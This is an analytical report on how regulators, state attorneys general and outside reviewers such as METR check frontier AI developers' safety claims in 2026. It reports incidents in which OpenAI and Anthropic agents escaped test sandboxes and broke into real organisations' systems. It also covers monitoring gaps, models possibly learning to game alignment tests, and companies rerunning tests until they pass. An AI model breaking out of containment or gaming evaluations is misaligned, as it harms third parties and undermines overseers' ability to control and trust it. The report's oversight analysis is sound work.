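For the largest company, the American penalty limit is 0.0025% of annual revenue. A developer that expected to lose more than $1 million by delaying a release could save money by breaking its own framework once, although it would risk lawsuits under other laws and damage to its reputation.

An EU fine takes time. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The provider can then see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, while a few named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full file. The public has no such access. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against the social network X in December 2023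 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later.

### The first requests, in August 2026

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The Commission's account is consistent with that date. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

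Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety and security. The Commission asked how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

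The question about access is useful because the AI Office can compare the company's answer with the evaluators' account. If a company wrote that outsiders had "extensive access" and the evaluators had kept emails showing that they got two days with a restricted version of the model, the office would have evidence from both sides. Security is harder to check from a written answer, because a company can describe its defences accurately and still have a weakness that nobody has found.

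The other set of questions, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these developers had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, also reports more than 30 companies, in the US, Europe and Asia, but that figure covers the requests as a whole. Both counts can be correct if most of the companies that received safety questions also received copyright questions.

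On 1 September Virkkunen issued a written statement about the requests. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says this was because they were only simple requests for information.

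Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and the word "simple" may have a legal meaning here. Under EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. It can be fined for not answering only after a second, binding request. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act, in which the Commission repeats an unanswered request before it can fine the company. Article 101 doesn't mention this extra step, so a company that ignored the first letter would still risk a fine.

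The copyright questions may have prompted some companies to publish summaries. The AIAL researchers found roughly twice as many public summaries in early December as in early August. But companies also released new models during those months, and some may have published because the Commission could now fine them, whether or not they had received a letter.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

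OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, and the escapes Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards, gave the AI Office something more specific to ask about. OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, but California's emergency office decided that the attack did not meet its reporting threshold.

The Commission's public tone hardened in September. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although providers must state their models' release dates and distribution channels on the documentation form.

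On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. The AI Office had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. This is the clearest case so far of a regulator finding developers' own accounts of their conduct insufficient.

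In November Uuk relayed a Commission spokesperson's description of questions sent to the two companies. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Press reports don't make clear whether these were the October questions or a further set.

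Some answers will be easier for officials to check than others. Hugging Face and the other victims have their own server logs, which officials can use to confirm when an attack happened and what the agents did there. A count of all incidents is harder to confirm, because an organisation may not know that an agent entered its network. To check changes in safety practices, the Commission would need dated versions of the companies' procedures and some evidence that staff followed them.

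By early December the Commission had received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was still assessing them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and received answers. It had not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

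In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and both companies were running tests. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an agent that breaks out of a sandbox by accident doesn't fit it well.

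The Commission has a better argument if the agents ran on a model already on the market, or on a version of one. The provider would have had a continuing duty to assess and reduce that model's risks, and the escape could be evidence of a poor assessment. People familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the model had never been on the market, the exemption would be much harder to overcome. OpenAI could also point out that the Hugging Face attack happened in July, before the article on fines applied, although the underlying duties had applied since August 2025.

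The companies now have a strong reason to answer accurately, whatever happens to that argument. The Commission could fine them for a misleading reply about a model that the Act covers, even if it decided that the incident itself was not a breach.

### What the American states can demand

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives the office that receives developers' reports an express right to see the tests behind them. If a company sends California's emergency office a summary stating that its internal models pose little risk, the office can ask questions, but the law doesn't require the company to hand over test logs. Companies don't have to give test logs to New York's new office, DIGIT, either, unless it writes rules requiring them to.

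The attorneys general have more power. California's can subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit, under a general state law on investigations. New York's can also do this when investigating repeated or persistent illegality or fraud in business. A subpoena could cover the 1,200 answers, the chemists' marks and emails about the result. The company could object in court, where a judge would normally ask whether the investigation was lawful and the documents were relevant to it.

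A subpoena can obtain only the records a company still has. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records, and destroying them after that can lead to serious penalties. But a company that routinely deletes transcripts after 90 days, when it expects no dispute, would normally not violate either AI law. The record-keeping duty that New York dropped from the RAISE Act would have prevented such deletion.

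The states also can't use these two laws to test a model themselves or take it off the market. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under other laws, seeking an injunction and penalties over its agents' behaviour. That case may produce records that SB 53 doesn't require, since each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months.

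New York has been building its enforcement offices before its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of DIGIT, the state's new AI oversight office. He is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who previously headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). EconoTimes reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November and can itself penalize certain violations involving disclosures and the fees that fund the office.

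On 17 November, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit was still hiring. James's office had already publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development. The portal may partly make up for the lack of test records, because workers could tell investigators which documents to subpoena. But the RAISE Act doesn't protect those workers from retaliation, so they would have to rely on general employment law.

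The federal government may also try to block state AI laws. Spangler notes that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge those that conflict with President Trump's policy of minimal regulation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by how much they could contribute to severe harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged that the company had rated this model "high" for cybersecurity.

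On 10 February the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework required. According to the blog post *They Asked for Regulation. Here's How It's Going*, these were safeguards against misalignment, which protect people if the model itself pursues aims its developer did not intend, rather than safeguards against criminal misuse.

OpenAI's defence was that the framework required them only for high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The two interpretations give different answers for only one kind of model:

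| Model | Midas Project's interpretation | OpenAI's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk, with long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| High cybersecurity risk, without it | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI's interpretation is plausible. A model that can work for hours without supervision has more opportunity to do damage on its own than one that stops after each step, so a company could sensibly reserve these safeguards for the more autonomous model. But OpenAI could have stated that condition plainly before the release. It explained its interpretation publicly only after a critic objected, when customers were already using the model.

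Even if a court accepted OpenAI's interpretation, someone would still have to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI ran the tests and decided what they meant. The attorney general could subpoena the results, but if the framework didn't define long-range autonomy by a measurable limit, experts could still disagree about whether the model had it. One might look at how many hours the model can work alone, and another at how often it completes its task.

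SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI's sincerity would matter less than what its framework's wording meant. To obtain a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Midas Project's interpretation was right. No public ruling or penalty appears to have followed. In September, the Midas Project made a new complaint that risk assessments were missing from later OpenAI releases.

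The Commission would also have been able to ask OpenAI, under Article 91, what the phrase meant and to request the autonomy tests. A misleading answer could have led to a fine. If still unsure, the Commission could have tested the model itself. It could also have accepted a binding commitment to clearer wording. But to fine OpenAI for leaving out the safeguards, it would have had to prove a breach of the Act, because a company's framework is not itself EU law.

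California's law does not discourage ambiguity, because a developer that writes an unclear rule in its framework can defend itself more easily later. A clear rule would read: "Every model rated high for cybersecurity must have these safeguards before release, whatever its autonomy." Under that rule, OpenAI could have added the safeguards, delayed the release, or changed the framework and published its reasons within 30 days.

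## What can outside reviewers and auditors establish?

On 20 October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review of the section of Anthropic's August risk report that rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. METR agreed with the rating but thought the report did not adequately support it. Its reviewers could not subpoena files or fine anyone, and they read Anthropic's confidential material only because the company let them.

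### What METR read and what it concluded

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report. The new rating covers models up to July 2026 and depends on a chain of claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

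Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had a fuller description of the tests than the public did, but not the test logs.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the assessment methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

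METR's reasons for agreeing matter. Suppose a catastrophe would require a model capable of causing one, training that left it with a harmful aim, and safeguards that failed to stop it. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together once in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who trusted only the capability estimate could not rule out a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. METR did not publish numbers like these, but its reasoning has the same weakness. A company that relies mostly on its models' limits has to make the argument again for each more capable model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 20 days after METR published its review of the July models.

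### How withheld evidence changed the reviewers' view

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to correct the mistake.

Anthropic may not have intended this. Describing an attack that its monitors missed would help an attacker far more than describing one they caught, so the passages a company has the best reason to hide are often the ones that make it look bad. An outside reviewer can at least tell the public whether the hidden material makes the company look better or worse.

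Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and method, and METR kept all its conclusions. But a veto right makes published reviews less informative even when nobody uses it, because companies could block the worst reviews and readers might not know that any were missing.

METR published two more reviews of Anthropic on 5 November, for which it had more access and different terms. Both concern how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. This speedup could make models dangerous faster than people can assess them.

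| What METR reviewed | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August report | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions | Risk probably low, but the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research section of the same report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |
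| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research in October | High access to non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations |

The finding about the threshold comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A company sets an early warning threshold to give itself time to prepare before a risk becomes serious, and it loses that time if it recognises months late that the threshold has been crossed. METR's review covered models dated 15 July and appeared almost four months later.

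METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had the heaviest redactions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

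That is better than silent redaction, but readers must still trust METR's judgement on the points where judgement matters most. If evidence has several plausible interpretations, two honest experts could read the same file and disagree. Readers who see only one expert's conclusion cannot tell whether another would have reached it.

Reviewers can also find weak reasoning even when they find no false statements. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 staff. If one in ten employees held a worrying opinion, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time (0.9^16). The survey could therefore be accurate and still not settle the question.

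METR sometimes uses data it has collected itself. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using its own measurements and non-public material (METR, 2026). Its measurements included the model's "time horizon", which did not depend on what Anthropic wrote in its report. Time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people.

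### Three statements an auditor might confirm

An auditor might confirm that a required document exists, that the company followed its own procedures, or that its reported results are true and support its conclusion. A company could call itself "audited" after any of these checks, so readers need to know which one the auditor carried out.

In the nerve agent test, chemists found usable help in 9 of 1,200 answers, against the company's limit of 12. An auditor would need different material for each statement:

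| What the auditor confirms | What the auditor would need | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | The published framework and test report | Every figure in them |
| The company followed its procedures | The dated note setting the limit, the chemists' marks and the minutes of the release decision | The requests may have been too easy, or the limit too high |
| The results are true and support the conclusion | All the requests, answers and settings, a log of every run, and access to the tested version | The model may behave differently in ordinary use |

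Checking that a document exists takes minutes. AIAL's researchers did this for the EU's training data summaries without any company's help.

Checking a result can take much longer. Suppose the chemists had missed four usable answers, so that the true count was 13 and the model should have failed. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, an auditor would have to reread about 630 of the 1,191 answers marked harmless. To be sure of finding all four, the auditor would have to reread all 1,191, which for this one test would take a chemist about 40 hours at two minutes per answer.

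A procedure can also exist without working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, software that detects dangerous requests or answers, had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. An auditor who confirmed only that the company had a classifier and a policy for using it could have missed the gap too. Testing the classifier with dangerous requests would have been a better check.

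Preparing for an outside review can improve a company's records before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude got onto the internet during hacking tests and broke into real organisations' systems, and it reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, they noticed a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

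Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

An auditor could not check this result by reading transcripts at random. If the auditor read 3,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the software had not flagged and found no incidents, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% contained one. Up to about 472,000 transcripts could still contain incidents.

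The auditor would learn more by testing the search itself. It is encouraging that the search found all four known incidents, but even if those were a random sample, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4). All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at recognising other kinds. The auditor could hide 59 realistic invented incidents among the transcripts. If the search found all of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of incidents like those.

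### Levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and published a framework with more than 30 other researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Brundage also wants labels that show how thorough an audit was.

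The framework's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's findings, not how safe the model is. A Level 4 audit could correctly report that a model is dangerous.

Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, and Fortune compares it to the external evaluations that AI companies already use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI. Level 4 would provide what The Decoder calls "treaty-grade" assurance. Governments that sign a treaty limiting AI would need evidence that is reliable even if a developer, or the country behind it, is trying to cheat.

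METR's October review would be near the bottom of this scale. The reviewers relied on one document written by Anthropic, so if Anthropic had left out a bad result, they might not have known. The November reviews used much more evidence, but Anthropic still controlled access. To resist deception, auditors would have to choose which files to open, collect some data without the company's help, and check that nobody had removed records before they arrived.

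The levels would help readers compare audits, but they would also give companies a reason to aim for the cheapest level that counts as an audit. If a law or a customer required an audit without specifying a level, a company could comply with a few days of restricted testing.

### The audits that are about to become compulsory

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

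Illinois's frontier AI safety law borrows many of its core duties from California's and New York's laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a summary of the bill the legislature passed, lists rules on auditors' access and on reporting, keeping and publishing audit results.

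Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from developers' own documents to independent verification. Akerman, another law firm, says more specifically that auditors will verify whether developers follow their published protocols. It compares the law loosely to securities regulation, because Illinois requires disclosure but does not judge which models are good or bad.

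On Akerman's interpretation, Illinois auditors will mainly confirm that companies followed their own procedures. This improves on California and New York, where an outsider usually has to wait for a leak, an incident or a lawsuit to learn whether a developer kept its promises. If the invented company behind Heron 2 claimed that its risk committee had reviewed the results before release, an auditor could ask for the minutes.

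An audit can be only as demanding as the framework it checks. Suppose one company promises that two outside chemists will grade every answer in its nerve agent test and that it will keep the answers for ten years. An auditor can check for the grades and the stored answers. If another company promises only to "consider expert input where appropriate", its auditor will have almost nothing to test, and the company could receive a report with fewer faults. A good auditor would list the promises that were too vague to check, and the public would learn more from that list than from a statement that the company had complied.

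Annual audits are also slow for this industry. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so an auditor may find that a company skipped a test on a model it has already withdrawn. The finding would still show how the company behaves, but it would come too late to protect the people who used the model.

The White House has set earlier deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

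The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards exist. That leaves time to negotiate contracts, but a company that chooses its auditor before then may choose one whose skills don't fit the standards. Internal controls are a company's own rules and checks, such as limits on who may approve a release or see the model's weights. Accounting firms have long experience of auditing such controls, but fewer of them could judge whether a test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents was any good.

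In Europe, where the code of practice asks for outside evaluators but not auditors of the whole company, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised the same problem in their November letter to the European Council, which Uuk reported. They complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, which fairly describes what the AI Office normally receives. The Commission has the legal power to check those declarations, and the three groups want it to have the capacity to do so. A power to inspect test results is of little use without enough people who can understand them. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

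### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the company it audits has a financial reason to be lenient, because it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

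AI regulators could copy all three changes: the state could choose the auditor, pay it from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat part of the work. The levy has a precedent in New York, which already charges large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act. Repeating the work would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could compare a meter reading with a legal limit.

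Reviewers can depend on a company for more than money. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

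Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report and a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The objection about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR will write, because METR has published its finding that Anthropic's report was far from adequate. It is still a good reason not to rely on METR alone. Friendship can influence how a reviewer interprets ambiguous evidence even when the reviewer hides nothing, and METR describes much of the evidence it saw in October as ambiguous.

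Few alternatives exist yet, because many qualified testers have worked for the developers. By its launch in January, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff, according to The Decoder. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage believes these donors want more scrutiny of their employers, and he may be right, but an institute that sets expectations for auditors should also consider how the gifts look.

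The shortage affects some audits more than others. An accountant with a few weeks' training could check whether a committee met before a release. Judging whether a test brought out everything a model can do takes much rarer skills. A state could start compliance audits soon and reserve the few specialists for the tests that matter most to a company's case for safety. If it required every auditor to judge everything at once, companies would probably get confident reports from auditors who could not support their conclusions.

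### Auditing without agreed criteria

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting standards, but nobody has agreed on equivalent standards for the risk of losing control of an AI model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is therefore premature given the state of the science. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests don't show that the risk is low, because training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests.

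Cotra would prefer outside teams to investigate specific questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry could join the discussion, and everyone could judge the investigators' competence. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could interpret the evidence for themselves.

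METR tried to do this when it investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It published an appendix on its methods, but Cotra acknowledges that the appendix left out the prompts and code, so another team could not repeat the analysis exactly. The November assessment of Anthropic fell further short because the company redacted most of the best evidence. If a second team with the same confidential access independently reached the same conclusion, that would partly make up for the redactions, because readers would have a reason to trust the conclusion without seeing the files.

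The lack of criteria matters much more for some audit findings than for others. An auditor can establish that a company left out a failed test, or reported a score from the wrong version of a model, without a theory of loss of control. But no standard exists for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so an auditor who declared it acceptable would only be adding another opinion to the company's.

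Martino Lena suggests a public taxonomy to make providers' own standards easier to examine. Providers decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, but they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Under the taxonomy, providers would state what they chose on each point but would remain free to choose.

An auditor could detect whether a company had rerun a test until its model passed. Suppose that random variation makes a model fail the nerve agent test in 60% of runs. A company that ran the test three times would get at least one pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6^3). If it published only the passing run, the result it documented would be accurate, and it might have broken none of its own rules. An auditor who asked how many times the company had run the test, and checked the answer against the computing logs, would find the other runs.
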